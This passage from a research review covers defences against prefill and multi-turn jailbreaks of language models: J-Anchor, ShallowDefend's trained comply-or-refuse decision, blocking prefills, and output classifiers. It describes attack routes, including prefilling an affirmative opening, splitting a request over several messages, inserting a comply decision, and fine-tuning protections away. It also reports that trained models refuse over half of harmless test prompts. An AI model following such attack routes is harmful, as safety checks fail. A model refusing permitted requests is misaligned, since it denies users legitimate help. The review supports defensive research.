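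To test whether the refusal signal mattered, Yang and colleagues applied the same kind of correction in random directions. On three of the four models, short prefills still succeeded between 34.5% and 49.5% of the time, so the choice of direction made a difference. On Gemma 4, random corrections cut the success rate to 0.3%. Almost any disturbance seems to stop harmful answers on that model, so its results are weak evidence about the refusal signal. The judge checked only for harmful content, so a garbled reply would have counted as a successful defence, just as a clear refusal would.

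J-Anchor doesn't require retraining the model, and it had little effect on accuracy in two sets of mathematics problems. Its main limitation is that the model has to detect the risk in a request before it replies. A request that looks harmless at first, such as one written as a computer program in CodeAttack, might not trigger the defence. Yang and colleagues also switched off the reasoning mode of both Qwen models, so they haven't shown that the method works when a prefill starts in the hidden reasoning.

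### Deciding before replying

The start of a reply has a large influence on the rest, and *ShallowDefend* uses this for defence. Its model writes a short assessment of what the user wants, then a decision to comply or refuse, and only then the reply. An agreeing word such as "Sure" can come only after the decision, so the choice of word matters less.

They designed this for attacks that spread a harmful request over several messages. Each message looks innocent, and by the last one a helpful opening seems natural. To train the model, they used reinforcement learning with a simple rule for the final turn of each conversation:

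reward = 1 if the decision is correct and the reply is not empty, and 0 otherwise.

The correct decision is to refuse if the conversation came from a harmful request and to comply if it came from a harmless one. The researchers built the conversations, so they knew the correct decision in advance and needed no judge to calculate the reward. The reply must not be empty, because otherwise the model could earn the reward by deciding to refuse and then writing nothing.

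The table compares the original models, the same models with instructions to use the new format, and the models after training. GPT-5 mini judged whether the replies were safe.

| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B, original | Llama-3.1-8B, instructions only | Llama-3.1-8B, trained | Qwen3-8B, original | Qwen3-8B, instructions only | Qwen3-8B, trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe replies, average of five tests | 59.9% | 66.3% | 90.4% | 46.1% | 71.8% | 93.4% |
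| Safe replies to attacks written by people | 38.0% | 44.3% | 58.5% | 22.3% | 46.9% | 75.2% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts refused | 10.0% | 8.0% | 20.4% | 7.2% | 14.8% | 26.4% |
| Harmless XSB prompts refused | 30.0% | 33.8% | 54.4% | 15.6% | 37.9% | 56.8% |

The training made both models much safer, although attacks written by people still often worked. The last row shows that both trained models refuse more than half of the harmless prompts in XSB, another test of excessive refusal. This seems inconsistent with the paper's description of the loss of helpfulness as modest. The model also has to write the assessment before every reply, which takes time and computation.

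The decision seems to account for most of the safety improvement. When the researchers removed it from the format but kept the assessment, safety fell in every test, and the model did worse than the original Llama against attacks written by people. Removing the assessment and keeping the decision reduced safety much less.

They also measured the KL divergence, token by token, between the trained model and the untrained one under the same instructions. The difference was spread across the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded, whereas Qi and colleagues had found that the difference from ordinary safety training was concentrated in the first few tokens. After the decision, the two models wrote similar replies.

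The paper says that this removes the single weak point created by shallow alignment, but it may only have moved it. The decision is still text in the model's output, and the researchers found that overwriting it made replies safer or less safe, depending on the new decision. Someone who could prefill the reply could therefore insert a decision to comply. Training made the model less likely to follow such a decision with a harmful reply, but the main tests used scripted conversations and no prefills. The paper leaves open how well the defence would work against attackers who adapt to it.

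### Blocking prefills

When a provider blocks prefills, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.6, an attacker has to get the model to write the affirmative opening itself. Blocking prefills would help a lot with a model like Coalson and Hong's Llama-3-8B, which resisted attacks in the prompt but not prefills, and much less with a model that readily writes such an opening and continues from it when the prompt contains an adversarial suffix.

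Blocking prefills in an API can't protect an open-weight model. Whoever runs the model can also leave out J-Anchor or the instructions that tell the model to decide first. INSEP and fail-closed training are harder to avoid because they change the model's parameters. But the fine-tuning result for INSEP suggests that an attacker with some harmful examples and modest computing power could undo that kind of protection.

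### Checking the whole exchange

On a hosted service, a separate classifier can check the user's request and the model's reply together. It can flag harmful content whether the reply starts with "Sure", "OK" or an apology. The meaning of a reply can also depend on the request. "He peeks at the bottom card" looks innocent on its own, but reveals the secret if the user has just asked how a card trick works.

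Anthropic has developed Constitutional Classifiers, filters that run alongside its models, and published a successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, in 2026. Filters like these have to be very accurate on harmless conversations, because these far outnumber harmful ones. Suppose a service handles a million conversations, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier blocks 95% of the harmful ones and 0.1% of the rest. It would block 95 harmful conversations and about 1,000 harmless ones, so more than nine out of ten blocked conversations would be harmless.

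The classifier also needs computing power for every conversation, including harmless ones. If it waits for the complete reply, the user has to wait too. If it checks the reply as the model writes it, some harmful text may reach the user before the classifier has enough text to detect the harm. It can also miss content it can't read, such as an answer in a code the user and the model share.
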